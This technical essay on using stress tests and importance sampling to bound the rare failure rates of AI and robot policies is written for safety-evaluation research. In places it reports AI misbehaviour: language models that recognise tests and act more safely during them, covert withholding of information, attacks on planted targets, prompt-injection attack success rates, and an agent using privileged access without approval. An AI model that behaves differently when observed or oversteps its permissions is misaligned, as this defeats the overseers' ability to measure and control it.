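The weights also assume that a policy behaves the same way in a test as it would in the same scenario in real use. A language model may be able to distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both models and humans were better at recognising tests in agent tasks than in chats.

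Recognising a test affects the estimate only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that it does. The study tested models for covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Experimentally raising this awareness reduced covert actions, and lowering it increased them. Both studies used models from 2025, so their figures are weak evidence of how well current models recognise tests.

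If a policy recognises 80% of the dangerous scenarios as tests and always behaves safely in those, the estimated failure rate will average a fifth of the true rate. More runs would reproduce the error, and so would a second proposal distribution if its scenarios were equally easy to recognise. Over-sampling hazards could make the problem worse, since a scenario with several unusual dangers may look more artificial than an ordinary one.

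The evaluator can look for this effect by running the same scenarios with and without signs of a test, such as invented company names or tools that return implausibly tidy data. A difference in failure rates shows that these signs matter, but finding no difference doesn't rule out an effect from signs that nobody thought to change. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test isn't a safe correction, because the remaining runs are no longer a random sample and the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. For failures common enough to count after release, the evaluator can compare the predicted rate with the real one. For the rarest failures, that comparison would take as long as the plain test that importance sampling was meant to avoid.

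## When an unweighted stress estimate is an upper bound

An evaluator who has no likelihood ratios can still report the unweighted share of failures among the stress runs. If the runs come independently from a fixed proposal Q, this share is an unbiased estimate of Q(F) for any policy. Duffey's rule that the share is a conservative upper bound on P(F) therefore holds on average if and only if Q(F) is at least P(F).

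### The covariance identity

Let f(x) be the probability that the policy fails in scenario x. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the *over-sampling ratio*, which is the inverse of the likelihood-ratio weight. A ratio of 5 means that the proposal draws the scenario five times as often as ordinary use does. If the proposal draws only scenarios that can occur under the base distribution, then

Q(F) = Σ q(x) f(x) = Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × f(x) = E_P[(q/p) f].

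The average of q/p under the base distribution is Σ q(x), which is 1. P(F) is therefore equal to E_P[q/p] × E_P[f], and subtracting it gives

Q(F) − P(F) = Cov_P(f, q/p).

The unweighted rate is an upper bound in expectation exactly when scenarios with a higher over-sampling ratio tend to have a higher failure probability, that is, when the covariance between the two is positive.

For strata, the identity becomes

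Q(F) − P(F) = Σ (g_h − W_h) p_h,

where g_h is stratum h's share of the runs, W_h its share under the base distribution and p_h its failure rate. This assumes that scenarios within each stratum appear in their ordinary proportions.

Dividing Q(F) by P(F) gives a version that is easier to use:

Q(F)/P(F) = E_P[q/p | F].

The right-hand side is the average over-sampling ratio of the failures that occur in ordinary use. Suppose an evaluator makes every scenario with a certain hazard k times as common. If that hazard accounts for at least 1/k of ordinary failures, the unweighted rate is at least the true rate, however rarely the test samples the other failures. With 30-fold over-sampling, the hazard needs to account for only about 3% of ordinary failures. An evaluator could use incident reports from an earlier version to check whether that is plausible.

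The unweighted rate can therefore still be an upper bound when the proposal misses a failure mode. In the example from Arief and colleagues with failures above 4 and below −3, the weighted estimate converges to about 1/44 of the true rate of 0.0014. But half of all runs from the proposal fail, so the unweighted rate is about 0.5, a valid but barely informative upper bound.

Some stress tests include scenarios that can't occur in ordinary use, such as a pedestrian moving at 80 km/h. If these make up a share m of the runs and the policy fails in a share v of them, Q(F) − P(F) gains the term m × (v − P(F)). Impossible scenarios therefore raise the unweighted rate only if the policy fails in them more often than in ordinary use, and they lower it if the policy handles them easily.

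### Conditions that guarantee the rule

Without an assumption about where the policy fails, no proposal other than the base distribution can guarantee an upper bound. Probabilities under P and Q both sum to 1, so a proposal that makes some scenarios more common must make others rarer. A policy that fails only in those rarer scenarios has a true failure rate above Q(F).

The simplest assumption that makes the unweighted estimate an upper bound is that every scenario in which the policy can fail is at least as common under the proposal as in ordinary use. Every failure then has an over-sampling ratio of at least 1, so the average ratio is also at least 1. The foggy-car example meets this condition, which is why its unweighted rate was too high.

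A weaker assumption is that the over-sampling ratio and the failure probability both rise with a single hazard score, such as rain intensity. To see why this is enough, draw two scenarios x and y independently from the base distribution. The scenario with the higher score has at least as high a failure probability and at least as high an over-sampling ratio, so the product

(f(x) − f(y)) × (q(x)/p(x) − q(y)/p(y))

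can't be negative. Its average is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either. The policy may fail in gentle rain too, where the proposal draws fewer runs than ordinary use would. If the over-sampling ratio depends only on the score, individual scenarios with the same score may also differ in danger, as long as the average failure probability rises with the score.

By the same argument, if the failure probability falls as the score rises while the over-sampling ratio still rises, the unweighted rate is a lower bound on the true rate rather than an upper bound.

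Uesato and colleagues use a proposal distribution whose over-sampling ratio is proportional to the square root of the failure probability their network predicts. If the predictions were perfect, this ratio would rise with the true failure probability, so the unweighted failure rate would be an upper bound on the true rate. The evaluator can also replace the square root with another positive power. With perfect predictions, this would change how much the unweighted rate overestimates the true one, but could not make it an underestimate.

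Uesato and colleagues point out that the relative sizes of the predictions matter more than their absolute sizes, because multiplying them all by a constant leaves the proposal unchanged. The covariance is positive if the network ranks the dangerous starting conditions roughly correctly, even if its predictions are imperfect. If the finished policy fails in conditions that the network predicts are safe, the covariance may be negative, and this can't be detected from the network's output alone.

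### Where the rule works and where it fails

In the three-regime example, giving each regime a third of the runs produces a pooled rate of

(0.00001 + 0.001 + 0.05)/3 = 0.0170,

which is about 243 times the true rate of 7.0 × 10⁻⁵. The two hazardous regimes fail most often and get many more runs than their shares of traffic, so the rule works. Adversarial scenarios are 333 times as common as in ordinary use and account for 72% of the true failures, which explains nearly all of the excess.

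A milder stress test of the same policy can produce an unweighted estimate below the true failure rate. Suppose the evaluator has no attackers available and leaves out the adversarial regime, but makes degraded conditions five times as common, so that they account for 5% of the runs. The pooled rate is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 5.95 × 10⁻⁵, which is 15% below the true rate. The estimate is too low even though the test over-samples conditions in which the policy fails a hundred times as often as in ordinary ones. With half the runs in degraded conditions, the pooled rate would be about 5.05 × 10⁻⁴, which is an upper bound even though the test still omits the main source of failures.

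The excess can also disappear when developers improve the policy. Suppose the policy also has the problem with failed software updates described earlier, which belongs to none of the three regimes and adds 10⁻⁴ to the overall failure rate. The true rate is then 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, still a hundredth of the pooled rate of 0.0170. The developers then train the policy on its stress failures until it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in each of the three regimes. The pooled rate falls to 10⁻⁵, but the true rate is still about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ because the update problem remains. The stress test overestimated the failure rate a hundredfold before this training, and it now underestimates the rate by a factor of about 11. An evaluator who has confirmed the rule on one version of a policy can't assume that it holds for the next.

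In Duffey's two-regime example, the result depends on the policy even when the proposal stays the same. The proposal raises the chance of turning adverse from 0.02 to 0.2 at each of the 20 steps. The first two policies in the table are Duffey's, and the other two are hypothetical.

| When the policy fails | True failure rate | Rate under the proposal | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
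| The system turns adverse in the first four steps (policy A) | 0.0776 | 0.590 | 7.6 |
| The system turns adverse at the first step (policy B) | 0.0200 | 0.200 | 10 |
| The system turns adverse exactly at the twentieth step | 0.0136 | 0.0029 | 0.21 |
| All 20 steps stay normal, and then only 1% of the time | 0.0067 | 0.000115 | 0.017 |

The last policy might have a memory leak that crashes it only after a long stretch of uninterrupted normal operation. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.98²⁰, or 0.0067. Under the proposal, only 0.8²⁰ of the runs, or about 1.2%, stay normal throughout, so the unweighted rate is 0.000115. An evaluator who reported this as an upper bound would understate the true rate by a factor of about 58.

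In that case the policy fails where nobody would look for a hazard. The third row is more worrying because the policy fails only when the hazard occurs. The proposal raises the probability that the system turns adverse at some point from 33% to 99%, but it also makes the change tend to come earlier. Changes in the first 12 steps become more common than in ordinary use, and changes in the last eight become rarer. As a result, a policy that handles early changes but not late ones looks almost five times safer under stress than it is.

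### The worst stratum

An evaluator who has measured a failure rate in every stratum doesn't need to rely on the covariance being positive. The overall failure rate is an average of the stratum rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them:

P(F) = Σ W_h p_h ≤ max p_h.

This holds for any mixture of the strata, so the evaluator doesn't need to know their shares. In the three-regime example, the failure rate stays at or below the bound of 0.05 even if all traffic comes from attackers, provided they use the same mix of attacks as in the test.

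Limits on each stratum's share of traffic make the bound much tighter. To compute the bound, the evaluator assigns the worst stratum as much traffic as its limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the shares add up to 1.

| What the evaluator knows about traffic | Upper bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| Adversarial share at most 1% | 0.0015 |
| Adversarial share at most 1%, degraded share at most 5% | 0.00056 |
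| Exact shares | 0.00007 |

The limits in the third row are five and ten times the true shares, and the bound is eight times the true failure rate. Rough limits like these are often easier to justify than exact shares, especially for attacks, whose frequency may change quickly.

The bound covers only scenarios in the tested strata. If a share δ of traffic falls outside them, the evaluator must assume that all of it fails and add δ to the bound. For the failed update, δ would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times the combined failure rate of the three known regimes. The scenarios tested within each stratum must also appear in their ordinary proportions or be more dangerous than usual. A red team's best attacks meet this requirement if ordinary attackers are less successful, but not if ordinary attackers use a simple trick that the red team never tried.

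An evaluator has to estimate the stratum rates from a finite number of runs. The highest estimate is an upper bound on the highest true rate in expectation, but it can fall below that rate in a single evaluation.

The pooled failure rate across strata does not have this guarantee. In the modest stress test above, the failure rate was 10⁻⁵ in the ordinary regime and 10⁻³ in the degraded regime. The pooled rate of 5.95 × 10⁻⁵ was below the true overall rate, while the degraded regime's rate was fourteen times the true overall rate. An evaluator without shares or weights should therefore report the rate for each regime and use the highest one as the bound.

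### A limit on the weights

Sometimes the evaluator can't calculate the weights but can say how large they could possibly be. If p(x)/q(x) is at most M in every scenario where the policy could fail, then

P(F) = E_Q[(p/q) f] ≤ M × Q(F).

Multiplying the unweighted rate by M therefore gives an upper bound in expectation. The original rule is the special case M = 1.

In the two-regime example, runs that stay normal throughout have the largest weight, (0.98/0.8)²⁰, so M is about 58 if the evaluator knows nothing about where the policy fails. For the policy with the memory leak, the bound is 58 × 0.000115, or 0.0067. The bound equals the true rate because all of this policy's failures have the largest weight.

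For policy A, the same limit gives 58 × 0.59, or about 34, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The bound becomes informative only if the evaluator can rule out failures in some of the runs:

| Where policy A could fail, as far as the evaluator knows | Largest weight M | Bound on the failure rate (true rate 0.0776) |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 58 | None, since 58 × 0.59 is above 1 |
| Only after the system turns adverse | 4.7 | None, since 4.7 × 0.59 is above 1 |
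| Only if the system turns adverse in the first four steps | 0.184 | 0.109 |

An evaluator who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the weights and get an unbiased estimate, so the limit is more useful when the base distribution is uncertain. Suppose half of the test trips are foggy, and the evaluator knows only that between 0.5% and 2% of ordinary trips are foggy. A foggy trip then has a weight of at most 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and a clear one has a weight of at most 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. A single limit M that covers all trips is therefore 1.99. Multiplying the unweighted rate of one in 20,000 by M gives an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true rate.

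The evaluator can get a tighter upper bound by applying a separate limit to each kind of trip. Multiplying the foggy failures by 0.04 and the clear-weather failures by 1.99 gives an average of 2 × 10⁻⁶, because the controller never fails in clear weather. This is twice the true rate. The evaluator didn't have to assume in advance that clear weather was safe, and a clear-weather failure would have counted almost fifty times as much as a foggy one.

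With defensive mixing, the unweighted rate also gives an upper bound. If a tenth of the runs are random trips from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10, so ten times the overall unweighted failure rate is an upper bound in expectation, however a red team chose the other runs. This bound is useful only if nobody recorded which runs were the random trips, because the failure rate among those trips alone is an unbiased estimate and never exceeds the bound.

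### Unknown selection probabilities in surveys

Survey statisticians face the same problem when people choose whether to take part. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means*, assume that each unit's probability of entering the sample is unknown but lies between two limits the analyst chooses. They find the lowest and highest values the self-normalised weighted average can take. They illustrate the method with needles collected by a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

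When the outcome is simply failure or success, the interval has a short formula. Let u be the unweighted failure rate, and let γ be the upper limit on the selection probability divided by the lower one. The highest possible value gives every failure the largest weight and every safe run the smallest:

γu / (γu + 1 − u).

The lowest value comes from doing the opposite and equals u / (u + γ(1 − u)). Apart from sampling error, the true odds of failure are therefore within a factor of γ of the observed odds. With an unweighted rate of 0.1% and γ = 10, the true rate lies between about 0.01% and 0.99%.

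For rare failures, the upper end is roughly γ times the unweighted rate. This resembles the bound with M, but γ describes how unequally the test treats different scenarios, so the evaluator can use it without knowing how often any scenario occurs in ordinary use.

A value of γ is hard to justify. Relative to real use, a red team may have written a particular elaborate jailbreak a million times as often as a particular plain question. With γ at a million and an unweighted rate of 0.1%, the upper end of the interval is 99.9%. If users send some kind of prompt that the red team could never have written, γ is infinite and the interval is uninformative.

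Assumptions about the shape of the outcome's distribution can narrow such an interval. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) uses assumptions such as symmetry or log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of the density to curve downwards, as it does for a normal distribution. These assumptions help with outcomes measured on a scale, but not with yes-or-no outcomes, for which log-concavity rules out no failure rate and symmetry would imply a rate of one half. An evaluator could make a shape assumption about a graded measure such as time to collision, but the estimated failure rate would then depend on the assumed shape of the tail, where there is little data to check it.

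Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) offer evaluators a more promising method in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*. They rule out weights that contradict facts about the whole population, such as response rates and the averages of known characteristics. With relatively few such facts, they obtained informative bounds on the effect of education on income in UK Biobank, a health study whose participants differ considerably from the general population.

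Traffic logs can supply this kind of fact. Suppose a stress set contains 50,000 long conversations with 40 failures and 50,000 short ones with 5. The unweighted failure rate is 0.045%, and with γ = 10 the upper end of the interval is 0.45%. If logs show that only 20% of real conversations are long, the evaluator can apply the formula separately to each group. The upper ends are 0.79% for long conversations and 0.10% for short ones. Weighting them by their real shares, which are easy to measure, gives 0.24%, nearly halving the bound.

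*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) limits a different quantity, the gap between the average outcomes of the sampled and unsampled units. Its example has six units with values between 0 and 1. The three observed values are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1, while the population average is 0.417. Without further assumptions about the other three values, the population average could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. Assuming that the two groups' averages differ by at most K narrows this range, but the range includes the true average only if K is at least 0.63.

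In a finite pool where each scenario always leads to the same outcome, Duffey's rule is that the failure rate among the tested scenarios is an upper bound on the pool's rate exactly when the untested ones fail no more often on average. If the untested scenarios might fail more often by as much as K, the bound rises by up to K. When the failure rate of interest is one in a million, K has to be about that small for the bound to be useful, so the evaluator needs to know nearly as much about the untested scenarios as the test was meant to reveal. If the tested scenarios are a random sample, the evaluator can calculate in advance how likely the difference in failure rates is to stay within K, but this isn't possible if they were chosen for their danger.

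### Adversarial search

Duffey suggests that evaluators can view adversarial scenario search as building a proposal distribution aimed at failures. This is reasonable if the search ends with a fixed distribution and then draws fresh runs from it. But a typical search chooses each scenario based on earlier results. Uesato and colleagues describe such a search as a series of distributions, each of which may depend on all earlier scenarios, and the search stops at the first failure. The share of runs that fail is then an average over many different proposals.

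Such a hit rate does not estimate a fixed frequency, because it depends on how long the search continues. Suppose a search takes 900 runs to find a weakness and then produces a failure on every later run. Its hit rate is 10% after 1,000 runs and 91% after 10,000, although neither the policy nor the search method has changed.

The results of attack tests on language models also depend on the attacker's effort. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when an attacker gets n attempts at a jailbreak over several turns, the model succeeds only if it resists all n. The card also reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, with 1,810 selected attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The attacks' estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

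The 8.5% is compatible with different success rates per attempt. If attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally vulnerable, the rate is about 0.6%. If attempts always succeed in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the others, it is 8.5%. The failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how good their attacks are, so neither number measures it.

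A search can, however, provide information about the worst case. Let f_max be the highest failure probability of any scenario. If the search finds a scenario x* that fails 30% of the time, then f_max is at least 30%. The overall failure rate P(F) is at most f_max, since an average can't exceed its largest component. These two facts alone don't determine whether P(F) is above or below 30%. To use 30% as an upper bound on P(F), the evaluator would have to show that no scenario is worse than x*, and failing to find a worse one in a search doesn't show that.

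The evaluator also needs fresh runs to measure how often x* fails. Suppose a search runs each of 1,000 scenarios ten times, and the policy's true failure rate is 5% in every one. There is a 64% chance that at least one scenario will show four or more failures. Reporting that scenario's failure rate as 40% would overstate the worst case eightfold, because the scenario was selected for its unlucky runs.

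Some simple searches do have a fixed distribution. To find failures, Uesato and colleagues draw n starting conditions from the base distribution, use their network to pick the one that looks most dangerous, and run the policy on it. If the network stays fixed and gives no two conditions the same prediction, the over-sampling ratio is

q(x)/p(x) = n × G(x)^(n−1),

where G(x) is the share of ordinary starting conditions that the network considers less dangerous than x. With n = 100, only the top 4.5% of conditions are over-sampled. A condition that the network places in the middle of the ranking practically never appears. If the policy fails mainly in conditions outside the top 4.5%, the hit rate can therefore be far below the true rate.

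The ratio also can't exceed n, so the probability that a round ends in failure is at most n times the true failure rate. Dividing that probability by n gives a lower bound on P(F), which may be enough to reject a policy. On the humanoid task, the search took about 33 episodes to find a failure. One in 33 would be a valid upper bound on the ordinary failure rate, but it would be more than 3,000 times too high.

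### Published rates on difficult prompts

Language model developers regularly publish unweighted stress estimates, and some warn readers about how to interpret them. The Astra system card again includes results on Challenging Prompts, and OpenAI states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI gave a similar warning about its joint safety evaluation with Anthropic, which used deliberately difficult test environments.

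These warnings don't describe the published rates as upper bounds. For factual errors, though, the Astra card states that OpenAI expects the test's error rates to be much higher than those in production. The test uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. In terms of the covariance identity, this selection over-samples conversations in which earlier models made mistakes. The claim is plausible if Astra tends to make mistakes on the same kinds of question. It would fail for a model that had learned to handle those questions but made new mistakes on questions that earlier models answered correctly.

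The same selection complicates comparisons between models. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and notes that this is why those models refuse less often than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data. These prompts test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks in its training, but they were still selected against the older models. The test may therefore overstate the older models' failure rates more than Astra's.

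OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both kinds of rate, which allows a rough check of the rule. On difficult prompts about sexual content, 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses broke the rules. When OpenAI replayed approximately representative ChatGPT conversations with the new model, the rate was about 0.07%. The prompts and labelling differ, so the ratio of about 74 is only approximate, but the stress rate is clearly higher and works as an upper bound on the failure rate for this category.

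The upper bound works less well for detecting change. Compared with the previous model, GPT-5.5, the violation rate fell slightly on the difficult prompts, from 5.6% to 5.2%, but rose in the replayed conversations, from 0.05% to 0.07%. The fall is small enough to be chance, and OpenAI tested the rise at a lenient 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, when the upper bound is 74 times the true rate, the true rate could rise a great deal unnoticed.

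In principle, the unweighted rate can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the two-regime example, policy B has a true failure rate of 2%. Another policy that fails only when all 20 steps stay normal, and then 5% of the time, has a true rate of 3.3%. Under the proposal, policy B fails in 20% of the runs and the other policy in only 0.06%, so the more dangerous policy looks much safer in the stress test.

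A stress rate of zero shows most clearly that the rule can't be taken literally. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target, which the model was not supposed to attack, in the surrounding test system. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. If the unweighted rate were a reliable upper bound, Astra's rate of unauthorised attacks in ordinary use would be zero. OpenAI doesn't conclude this, and notes that the test covers two planted services during unusually hard exercises and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

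OpenAI also simulated Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, its coding agent, and Astra still sometimes overstepped its instructions, for example by using privileged access without clear approval. Overstepping is a broader failure than attacking a planted service, so the two results are consistent. But the stress test's zero was not an upper bound on misbehaviour in general, because the test over-sampled one temptation and left out the others.

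Many of these tests also run the model without the finished product's safeguards, such as classifiers that block harmful answers. If the safeguards can only remove failures, this makes the measured rates conservative for a reason unrelated to sampling. The model alone then fails at least as often as the product in every scenario, so its failure rate is an upper bound for the product's under the same distribution. That condition probably holds for harmful answers, but it may not hold for a failure such as leaving a suicidal user without help, which a blocked answer might cause. A model that recognises the test and behaves better as a result would lower the measured rate, making it less conservative.

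## Setting an upper confidence limit and deciding on a policy

The unweighted failure rate from stress runs can be an upper bound in expectation and still fall below the true rate in a single evaluation. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of stress runs and 0.1% of ordinary ones. The stress rate is ten times the true rate on average, but 100 stress runs have a 37% chance of containing no failures, which would give an estimate of zero.

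To decide on a policy, the evaluator needs an *upper confidence limit*, a number computed from the data that is at least the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated evaluations, such as 95%.

### The exact binomial limit

If the runs are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use this to give a limit that is valid for any number of runs and any policy. Let δ be the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. If k of n runs fail, the limit is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. With no failures, the limit q satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = δ, so

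q = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%, because a policy with a higher failure rate would get through 300 runs less than 5% of the time. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Some common alternatives don't work for rare failures. Duffey uses bootstrap intervals by default, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. If none of those runs failed, no resample will contain a failure, so both ends of the interval are zero. Duffey also permits Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals when the number of runs is modest. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is the exact limit above. The one-sided Wilson limit after 300 clean runs is 0.89%, but a policy that fails 0.9% of the time has a 6.6% chance of producing 300 clean runs, which is higher than the intended 5% error rate.

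A binomial confidence limit applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. After 300 stress runs without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under stress is at most 1%. The same limit holds for ordinary use only if failures are at least as frequent under stress as in ordinary use.

### Limits across regimes

The evaluator can get an overall upper limit by computing a limit for each regime, multiplying it by the regime's share and adding up the results. The overall limit can be too low only if at least one regime's limit is too low, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the regimes' error probabilities. With three regimes and an overall error probability of 5%, each regime can have an error probability of about 1.67%.

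Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 runs in each of the ordinary, degraded and adversarial regimes and sees no failures. Each regime's limit is about 0.41%, and so is the overall limit. The ordinary regime makes up 98.9% of scenarios and accounts for 98.9% of the limit. The policy in the earlier three-regime example fails in 5% of adversarial scenarios, so it would typically give results like these:

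| Regime | Share | Failures in 1,000 runs | Limit for the regime | Contribution to the overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 0 | 0.41% | 0.404% |
| Degraded | 0.010 | 1 | 0.60% | 0.006% |
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 50 | 6.7% | 0.007% |

The overall limit is now 0.42%, while the true rate is 0.007%. Most of the limit reflects ordinary failures that 1,000 runs could have missed, so fifty adversarial failures barely change it.

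The evaluator can lower the limit by splitting the error probability unequally, as long as the split doesn't depend on the results. If the ordinary regime gets 4.8% and the other two get 0.1% each, the limit after no failures in any of the three regimes falls from 0.41% to 0.31%. Drawing all 3,000 runs from the ordinary mix and seeing no failures would give a limit of 0.10%, but the sample would contain only about three adversarial scenarios. An evaluator who also needs a limit for attacks has to accept a higher overall limit or make more runs.

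Nakayama instead uses a normal approximation, adding a multiple of the estimated standard error to the stratified estimate. The approximation becomes accurate as the number of runs grows. But if no failures occur in any stratum, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the upper limit is also zero.

### Limits for weighted estimates

The binomial limit doesn't apply to a weighted estimate, because failing runs can have different weights. To set a limit for the mean of w(x)1_F(x), the evaluator needs to know how large that product can be. Vincent and colleagues explain that setting any limit on a mean requires some knowledge of this kind, because a very rare but very large value can raise the mean a great deal without appearing in the sample. Here, that value would come from an unseen failure with a huge weight.

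Suppose no failing run can have a weight above M. *Hoeffding's inequality* then gives the upper limit

p̂ + M √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This limit ignores how much the observed results vary. An *empirical Bernstein* limit uses their sample variance V:

p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The largest weight now appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

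The table applies both formulas to policy B, which has a true failure rate of 2% in Duffey's two-regime example. It assumes 10,000 runs with a proposal that raises the chance of turning adverse to 0.2 per step, and a weighted estimate of exactly 2%.

| What the evaluator can justify | Largest weight M | Hoeffding limit | Empirical Bernstein limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any run might fail | 58 | 73% | 7.1% |
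| Any run might fail, but a tenth of runs come from the base distribution | 10 | 14% | 3.0% |
| Only runs that turn adverse can fail | 4.7 | 7.8% | 2.5% |

The data are nearly the same in every row, so the differences come almost entirely from M. Plain sampling would give a slightly lower limit than any of these, since the exact binomial limit for 200 failures in 10,000 ordinary runs is about 2.2%. The weighted estimate has a much lower variance, but the last term of the Bernstein limit outweighs that advantage.

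*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by the assurance company DNV, describes such a guarantee, in which testers can state, at a chosen confidence level such as 99.9%, that the true failure probability is no greater than the computed limit. The method comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026). They first train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to predict the boundary between safe and failing starting conditions. They enclose the predicted failures in a simple geometric region and draw some runs from it and the rest from the base distribution. This is defensive mixing, so M is 1 divided by the base distribution's share of the runs. They then compute the empirical Bernstein limit.

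The proof requires independent runs from a fixed proposal, so the runs that trained the Gaussian process can't count towards the limit. An inaccurate prediction of the failure region raises the limit but doesn't invalidate it. DNV states that the guarantee also depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate base distribution.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and an error probability of one in a million, the weighted limit was 0.0138 and the binomial limit from plain sampling was 0.0143, compared with a true rate of about 0.0137. Their formula puts the limit about 0.0002 above the estimate at these settings even with a perfect proposal, so the estimate was probably slightly low.

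This failure was not rare. It would occur about 13,700 times in a million plain runs. For much rarer failures, the method has no advantage over plain sampling. Likelihood-ratio weights average 1 under the proposal, so if every run might fail, M is at least 1. At 95% confidence, the last term of the Bernstein limit alone is then at least 8.6/n, while the whole limit for n plain runs without a failure is 3/n.

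A better formula could reduce the 8.6, but no formula can give an upper limit below about 3/n after a clean test unless the evaluator knows something about where failures lie. All the failures may be among the scenarios that the proposal makes rarer, in which case the test is less likely to find them than plain sampling. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million clean runs, or a justified assumption that rules out failures in the scenarios the test rarely samples.

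### A region that contains every failure

Arief and colleagues make such an assumption about the shape of the failure region, which they call *orthogonal monotonicity*. It says that if the policy fails in some scenario, it also fails in every scenario at least as extreme in every respect. Suppose scenarios vary in how hard the car ahead brakes and how wet the road is. If the controller avoids a crash under hard braking on a wet road, it must also avoid one under gentler braking on a drier road. A single safe run therefore shows that a range of milder scenarios is also safe.

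The method has two stages. The first learns a region that contains every failure, and the second estimates the probability of that region:

1. Run the policy in scenarios from any method that finds failures, such as the cross-entropy method, and record which runs are safe.
2. For each safe run, mark every milder scenario as safe. Any scenario that remains unmarked might fail.
3. Train a neural network to separate failing from safe scenarios, and adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the marked area. The rest is the learned region.
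4. Find the most likely scenario in the learned region, then the most likely one in the part that the first doesn't cover, and so on until the whole region is covered. These are the *dominating points*.
5. Draw scenarios from a mixture of normal distributions centred on these points, and use likelihood-ratio weights to estimate the probability of the learned region.

Step 3 needs the network because the marked area's jagged edge produces far too many dominating points. In a car-following test, using the marked area directly gave 5,644 dominating points, and the network reduced them to 42. Step 5 doesn't require running the policy, because the network determines whether a scenario is in the region.

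The learned region contains all failures and usually some safe scenarios too, so its probability is at least the failure rate. A poor network makes the region larger than necessary, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Because the region's boundary is known, its probability is easier to estimate than the rate of unseen failures.

The guarantee also covers sampling error in the second stage. The evaluator can take enough draws that the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 10% below the true failure rate. Dividing the estimate by 0.9 then gives a 95% upper confidence limit. If the variance of one weighted draw equals the square of its mean, this takes 2,000 draws. The required number of draws grows slowly as failures become rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of the failure rate.

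In the two-dimensional example where the cross-entropy method missed part of the failure region, the new method's upper bounds were always valid, even for failure probabilities as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The new method drew its first-stage scenarios from the cross-entropy method's flawed proposal, but it corrected for the flaw by using those runs only to learn the failure region.

Without monotonicity, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a controller has an emergency mode that activates only when the car ahead brakes very hard. It might handle the hardest braking safely but crash under moderate braking, and the method would wrongly mark the moderate scenarios as safe because the extreme run was safe. Arief and colleagues describe their car-following test as only close to monotone, so its bounds have empirical support but no proof. For language models, it is unclear what would make one prompt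 more extreme than another in every respect.

The method also requires a known distribution of scenarios, which the AISTATS version assumes is normal. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to most distributions whose tails shrink at least exponentially. The extended theory does not cover distributions in which extreme values are more common, such as those of some financial losses.

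### Accepting a policy

The evaluator accepts the policy only if the upper confidence limit is at or below a tolerance chosen in advance. Vincent and colleagues prove that if a policy's failure rate exceeds the tolerance, this rule accepts it with probability at most δ. Nakayama uses the same kind of rule for nuclear power stations, where US regulations require safety analyses at 95% confidence.

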